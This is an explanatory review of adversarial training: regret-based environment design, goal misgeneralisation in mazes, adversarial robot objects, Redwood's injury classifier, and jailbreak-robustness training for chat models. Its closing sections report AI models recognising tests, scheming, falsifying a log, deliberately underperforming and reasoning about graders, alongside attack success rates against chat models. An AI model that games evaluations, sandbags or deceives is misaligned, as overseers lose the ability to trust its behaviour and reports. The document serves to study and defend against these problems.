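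The final policy keeps the original limit on worst-case regret. In each round, the worst regret over the remaining levels falls or stays the same. The practical version, ReMiDi, runs only a few rounds and rejects levels that the agent couldn't distinguish from earlier ones.

One test compared Robust PLR with ReMiDi on a task with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The adversary could show the agent the answer or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the rewards by ten. Guessing a hidden answer leaves a regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is at most 2. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent was always right when the answer was visible. With hidden answers, both agents chose correctly about once in 64 tries, the best possible rate.

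The results were similar for four simulated walking robots. The adversary could replace the walking task with one that required an arbitrary action, and the robot couldn't observe which action was required. An ant-like robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with Robust PLR.

Beukman and colleagues built these tests to produce stagnation, and they note that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. This is partly because a single policy can often do well on every level, and partly because practical methods measure regret imprecisely, which accidentally keeps them from repeatedly selecting the same few levels. Better estimates of regret could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can occur in which levels. The experimenters could compute this exactly in their simulations, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

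### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, "go to the corner" works about as well as "go to the cheese". When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that learned the corner rule runs efficiently to an empty corner. The corner is a spurious feature, and moving the cheese is a correlation shift.

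A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly while losing more than some amount C of the true return. Returns are scaled from 0 to 1, and α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and deployment. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment, where it loses more than βC of the true return.

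For example, suppose one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing. A mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.001 on average in training. If every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.8. The theorem shows that such a policy exists but does not show that training will find it.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible:

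$$U_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}U_{\text{deploy}}(\pi')-\varepsilon$$

The deployment levels are among those the adversary could have chosen, so the regret there can't exceed the worst-case regret. When the policy can observe the whole level, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, so the regret on the deployment levels is at most ε.

This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

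- The levels available to the adversary include those the agent will meet in deployment.
- The adversary finds the highest regret. If it only comes close, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- The agent can observe everything relevant about the level. Otherwise the bound gains an extra term, which can be large in cases like the T-mazes.
- The reward is correct in the distinguishing levels.

Both theorems also require a policy to be within ε of an optimum, but one requirement is much harder to meet. A policy can be within ε of the best average return and still fail completely on a few levels, whereas being within ε of the minimum worst-case regret means being nearly optimal on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to being nearly optimal under every possible distribution of levels. The theorem therefore identifies the right objective, but the training method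 still has to reach it.

### How rare the telling levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three types of maze, each 13 tiles wide:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing ones.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese and a dish share a tile in most training levels and are usually apart in distinguishing ones. Reaching the dish earns nothing.
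- **Keys and chests.** Each key opens one chest, and only chests earn a reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomisation with Robust PLR and with ACCEL, which also makes edited copies of the levels it has stored. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls and starting places but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

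With domain randomisation, agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. These agents did well on ordinary levels and were good at reaching the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, so they could navigate but had learned the wrong goal. In the corner maze, every regret-based method still worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. The strongest method was ACCEL with exact regret, which a separate program computed by solving each maze. It worked in all three types of maze even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

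Regret-based training took about twice as long on the same hardware, but the extra time doesn't explain its advantage. In the dish maze, training with domain randomisation for up to 1.5 billion steps overcame the problem when one level in 1,000 was distinguishing. When such levels were rarer, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

The dish maze was also deliberately biased towards failure by showing the agent the dish in six input channels and the cheese in only one. With one channel for each, domain randomisation was fairly robust too, even when distinguishing levels were rare. How often an agent needs to see such levels thus depends on how prominent the misleading feature is.

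Robust PLR can only keep levels that its generator happens to produce, so its agents still learned the wrong goal once distinguishing levels became rare enough. When there were none at all, ACCEL's restricted edits couldn't create any either. Edits that could move the cheese solved this, but a developer has to make the cheese's position editable. Developers need the same kind of foresight when they choose AdvST's list of image operations. Even some of the better agents failed when the cheese was in particular places.

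The most serious failure came from estimating regret without a program that solves the maze. The practical estimator treats the highest return achieved so far on a level as the best possible return. In levels with many keys and few chests, agents rarely earn a high return by chance, so the estimated regret was too low. ACCEL therefore passed over the levels it should have selected, and it did worse than domain randomisation in this maze.

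### Regret and a mistaken reward

Regret measures how far an agent falls short according to the reward function, so it is useful only if that function is right. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner even in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that goes to the cheese in these levels has high measured regret, so the adversary selects them, and training teaches the mouse to ignore the cheese. This resembles a mislabelled image much more closely than the blocked maze does, because the training signal is wrong and the adversary's search makes such errors more common in training.

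Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward function is correct in rare levels, but acknowledge that it may be wrong there. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in these levels, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to have checked.

### DRAGEN: generating objects and scenes for robots

A few numbers can describe a maze completely, but not a mug or a photographed background. For environments like these, Ren and Majumdar (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, search the compressed codes of an autoencoder trained on example objects or scenes. Their method, DRAGEN, uses the penalty form of worst-case training that Sinha and colleagues developed, but measures distance between codes and replaces the loss with a prediction of how badly the robot will do with an object. It needs this prediction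 because a physics simulator provides no gradient. DRAGEN also limits how quickly the prediction can change with the code, so that a large change in the code corresponds to a real difference in difficulty.

After initial training of the robot's policy, DRAGEN repeats these steps 30 times:

1. Run the policy on every object in the dataset and record its true cost.
2. Train the autoencoder and the cost predictor together on these results.
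3. Draw some objects and move their codes uphill until the predicted cost has risen by a set amount, about 20% of its current range.
4. Decode the new codes into objects, add them to the dataset and retrain the policy.

The simulator tests the policy directly on each new object, so a mug with a narrower opening needs no stored label. However, DRAGEN searches for objects with high cost rather than high regret, and an object that no gripper could lift would also have a high cost. Only the penalty on distance and the limit on each move make the search less likely to produce such an object.

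Ren and Majumdar trained a controller to swing a simulated pendulum upright using a camera that showed only a background picture. They trained it on 200 pictures of a coloured landmark and tested it with landmarks that were larger, smaller, or in different positions. Their method, DRAGEN, beat random noise and random cutouts on all of these tests. In a second experiment, the backgrounds were handwritten digits, taken from MNIST for training and USPS for testing. DRAGEN did best on five of the seven digits and about as well as the strongest alternative on the other two.

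Replacing the search with random changes of roughly the same size to the autoencoder's code removed the advantage over ordinary augmentation. This suggests that the adversarial search helps, but the random version also trained its autoencoder without the cost predictor, so its code was different too.

The other task was grasping objects with a robot arm. The policies trained on 255 simulated objects, and the tests included 205 others. DRAGEN did better than training without new objects, domain randomisation (which joined simple shapes at random), and adding objects from EGAD, an existing collection whose objects vary widely in complexity and difficulty. Ren and Majumdar then tried three trained policies per method on a real arm with 40 everyday objects, and DRAGEN again did best.

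The randomly joined shapes and most of the EGAD objects looked unrealistic, and adding either kind gave worse results than adding nothing, even on the training objects. DRAGEN's objects were both more realistic and chosen for difficulty. The grasping experiments did not include realistic objects chosen at random, so they don't show how much the adversarial choice contributed.

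## Language studies: rewriting text without changing its label

A search for adversarial images can change every pixel slightly, but a search over text has to change whole words or characters. It can instead perturb the numbers that represent each word inside the model, as Yi and colleagues did with BERT, but the perturbed numbers usually match no real sentence, so nobody can read the result and check its label.

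A single word can also reverse the meaning. A classifier that sorts film reviews should mark "The film was never dull" as positive. Here are two one-word edits:

- "The film was never boring" is still positive.
- "The film was often dull" is negative.

Counting the changed words can't separate edits that keep a text's label from edits that change it. Comparing the words' numerical representations may not help either, because words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* that earlier methods usually avoid the problem by making only very small or rule-based edits that should keep the label. Human attackers change much more of the text, so researchers who want to imitate them have to pay people to label the new text or accept that some labels will be wrong.

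### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, paid for labels in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They wanted to know whether adversarial training could make a serious failure extremely rare. In their test task, a language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Missing an injury counted as a catastrophic failure.

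The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, each an excerpt with a continuation. The team then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote snippets that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept paraphrases that the classifier still scored as safe. This gave 12,514 examples.
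3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 examples.

People labelled all the new snippets, so the team didn't have to assume that a rewrite kept its label. Labellers found an injury in 46% of the handwritten snippets, 62% of the tool-assisted ones and only 21% of the paraphrases. Selection probably explains part of the low figure for paraphrases, because a paraphrase that has lost the injury is more likely to pass the classifier. Automatically labelling every rewrite "injurious" would have mislabelled most of the paraphrases, which instead served as examples of harmless text.

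To keep the amount of training data constant, the team removed one original snippet for every adversarial one it added. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find a failure.

| Method of attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Failures therefore took about twice as long to find. They also seemed milder, although that judgement comes from one researcher who rated ten snippets per classifier. Ziegler and colleagues found no change on randomly chosen stories, where the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Those were too few errors to reveal anything but a very large difference. Both classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, because the team set the filter to reject anything that scored above about 0.2%.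 Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

Ziegler was more critical in a later post under his username, dmz (2022), *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its goal, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. He also regretted the positive tone of the original announcement. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random stories, and some blatant failures remained. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this continuation a 0.10% probability of being injurious, so it passed the filter.

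The post gives several explanations. The contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they wrote mostly borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of these particular attacks. The classifier also had only 304 million parameters and may have been too small to follow some of the stories. Ziegler didn't think the project proved that adversarial training fails, since better training choices might have improved the result.

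### Learning to write like a human attacker

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues tried to make better use of human-written attacks that others had collected. Their main task was natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The Adversarial NLI collection contains three rounds of sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier, with a stronger classifier in each round. The researchers trained on the first round, which has 16,900 examples, and tested on all three.

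They built two generators. *Direct imitation* trains a language model to imitate the human attackers' sentences, given a first sentence and a label. *Imitation with controlled exploration* (ICE) adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. The comparison included TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace individual words. The table shows test accuracy in per cent and the share of generated examples with correct labels, based on the researchers' check of 100 examples per method.

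| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | – |
| With TextFooler examples added | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 51% |
| With BERT-Attack examples added | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 | – |
| With direct imitation added | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 39% |
| With ICE added | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 78% |

Imitating people raised accuracy on the two later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Replacing words lowered accuracy on round 2 and barely raised it on round 3. Even the best scores are low for a task with three possible answers.

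In the label check, only 39% of the direct-imitation examples had the right label, not much better than picking one of three labels at random, yet they helped far more than TextFooler's examples. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues conclude that label accuracy doesn't predict which method will be most useful. Difficulty didn't predict usefulness either, since TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the round 1 classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for ICE.

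Three methods are too few to show that labels hardly matter. ICE, which had the cleanest labels, also had the best accuracy on two of the three rounds, and the methods differ in many other ways. Human attackers may also favour certain phrases when they aim for a certain answer, and the badly labelled examples, which imitate theirs, may have helped by teaching the classifier those habits. That would raise scores on later rounds from the same kind of attacker without making the classifier better at inference. The extra training did lower accuracy on ordinary inference datasets.

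The method needs fewer human examples than the full set, but it is unclear how many fewer. A generator trained on 1,024 examples improved accuracy on both later rounds, while one trained on 500 helped only on round 3. But the classifier had already trained on all 16,900 examples, so the experiment tested only how much data the generator needs, not how well the whole method would work with 1,000 human attacks. The attackers also had no chance to respond to the improved classifier.

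On a second task, detecting hate speech, the gains on later rounds were about the size of the error margins. With ICE, the probability of ranking a hateful message above a harmless one rose from 0.78 to 0.80 on one round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the next.

### Covering more ways of asking

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses a request in one wording may answer it in another. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trace this to the training data in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Adversarial training usually starts from a fixed set of harmful requests and searches for the worst small perturbation around each. This can make a model robust near those requests but not to most other ways of asking, just as a search close to MNIST digits never reaches a photographed house number.

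Distributional adversarial training uses a second language model to sample many varied prompts that could lead to a harmful answer. It then applies the usual adversarial perturbations to those prompts and trains the chat model to refuse them. The rewritten prompts don't have to keep their original meaning, because the aim is to prevent the harmful answer whatever prompt leads to it. Label errors are still possible. If a harmless prompt gets into the training set, the model learns to refuse it.

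Hu and colleagues prove that the sampled prompts can stand in for real ones if the two distributions are close:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{sampled}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

The two R terms are the average worst-case losses on real and sampled prompts, M is the largest possible size of the loss, and ε is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. Like the bound for PAPT++, this one guarantees nothing when ε is 1, and the experiments don't measure ε. Training also uses a small selected share of the sampled prompts, whose distribution differs from the one in the theorem.

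The tests used 100 harmful behaviours and five kinds of attack. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta. An attack on a behaviour counts as successful if at least one of the five kinds produces the harmful answer. Helpfulness is the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Training | Attacks succeed | Helpfulness |
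|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 0.66 |
| Adversarial perturbations of fixed prompts | 88% | 0.46 |
| MixAT, the best earlier method | 77% | 0.46 |
| Sampled prompts without perturbations | 88% | 0.54 |
| Sampled prompts with perturbations | 36% | 0.46 |

Training with varied prompts alone or adversarial perturbations alone left the model open to attack on 88% of behaviours, but training with both reduced this to 36%. Few of the image experiments separate the effects of diversity and hardness this clearly. On a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, the combination left 18% of behaviours open to attack, compared with 75% for MixAT.

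Most of the advantage over MixAT comes from one of the five attacks, which generates prompts in much the same way as the new training method. On Llama, that attack succeeded 77% of the time against MixAT and 32% against the new method. None of the other four attacks succeeded more than 8% of the time against either method, and MixAT did slightly better on three of them. None of the five attacks tests the everyday rewordings that motivated the research. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wider sampling protects against the kind of prompt it samples, but much weaker evidence that it protects against other kinds.

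Helpfulness fell from 0.66 to 0.46 on Llama and from 0.75 to 0.46 on Qwen. Refusing a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one is the language version of excessive invariance. Ordinary adversarial training reduced helpfulness just as much on Llama, so the sampled prompts don't seem to be the main cause. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues increased the number of sampled prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, with little change in helpfulness. General knowledge scores barely changed for Llama, but Qwen's accuracy on easy science questions fell from 86% to 82%.

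### The case for widening alignment training

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2023) treats vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a failure under distribution shift, and adversarial training as a way to expand the training distribution. The survey includes *unrestricted* adversarial training, which can use any input that makes the model fail, including text written from scratch.

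The same approach could be applied to alignment. A model may learn good conduct mainly from short conversations and small tasks, then work as an agent with access to money, computers or other people's data. It may have to decide whether to accept a correction or use a password it found by accident. If training never covered such decisions, its developers are relying on extrapolation. They could instead generate many such scenarios and reward the right choice in each, varying the setting, length and wording so that the model doesn't tie good conduct to one format.

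Goal misgeneralisation strengthens the argument. Ji and colleagues point out that a model that does what people want and one that does whatever earns their approval can look identical in training. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. A second camera angle would have exposed the problem, but more examples of successful grasping would not. In the maze experiments, levels with the cheese away from the corner exposed a similar problem.

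Widening the training data does not always harm ordinary performance. Ji and colleagues report that unrestricted adversarial examples have, surprisingly, not harmed it, and they cite the Redwood experiment among others. However, Hu and colleagues found a drop in helpfulness.

### Labels that depend on values

A search for new images can start with changes that preserve the label, so that a picture of a dog still shows a dog. Fewer changes preserve the label when it describes how an agent should act. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to delete last year's log files. The agent should normally do it, but it should refuse if an auditor has asked for the files. If an auditor might ask for them next month, sensible people will disagree about what the agent should do, so the rewritten scenario has no settled label.

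An adversarial search makes this worse because, near a contested boundary, it can easily find cases where the model disagrees with the stored label, and in many of them the label is wrong. The Redwood contractors drifted towards borderline cases even with a concept as plain as physical injury. In one sample of attacks on the final classifier, the worst snippet only hinted that a character's father had already died. The team needed a written definition of injury and a third labeller whenever two disagreed, and "honest" and "fair" would be harder to define.

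Developers could keep only the scenarios on which most labellers agree, as Tramèr and colleagues did with altered digits. This keeps the labels reliable but removes many of the hard decisions that the wider training was supposed to cover. A model trained to predict human judgements could label far more scenarios. But Ji and colleagues warn that training can exploit errors in such a model, and an adversarial search would tend to find scenarios where those errors are common.

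A few thousand scenarios that reward an agent for stopping when told to may also have little effect if millions of others in the rest of training reward it for finishing the task by any means.

### Learning to recognise tests

Rare, high-stakes scenarios often look artificial, so a model trained on them may learn to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. Looking like a test is a spurious feature because it correlates with strict grading in training, while a real decision with the same stakes may look ordinary.

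Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was unusual. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic also found that the model's internal recognition of test scenarios grew during training and influenced its behaviour. When researchers suppressed this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

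A talk titled *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a similar pattern in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals of their own, and training the models to reason about written rules against it reduced such behaviour about 30-fold. The models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may reflect better recognition of tests.

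Training on test-like scenarios can't be the only cause. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined a stage of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and contained no alignment scenarios. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, writes that his team removed examples with such remarks from its anti-scheming training data, and awareness still rose. So leaving artificial scenarios out of training probably wouldn't prevent the problem, although adding them could still make it worse.

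Later alignment training had mixed effects on o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. The table compares o3 at the end of capability training with the released model on three tests.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
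| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

The first row looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. The second row shows that a model can think more about oversight and still behave worse.

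When developers add a scenario to the training set, they can no longer use it as a test. Some scenarios about honesty or control therefore have to stay out of training, as with Hendrycks and Dietterich's image corruptions. These scenarios also have to look like ordinary use, because if they look as artificial as the training scenarios, a model could pass them just by recognising the type.
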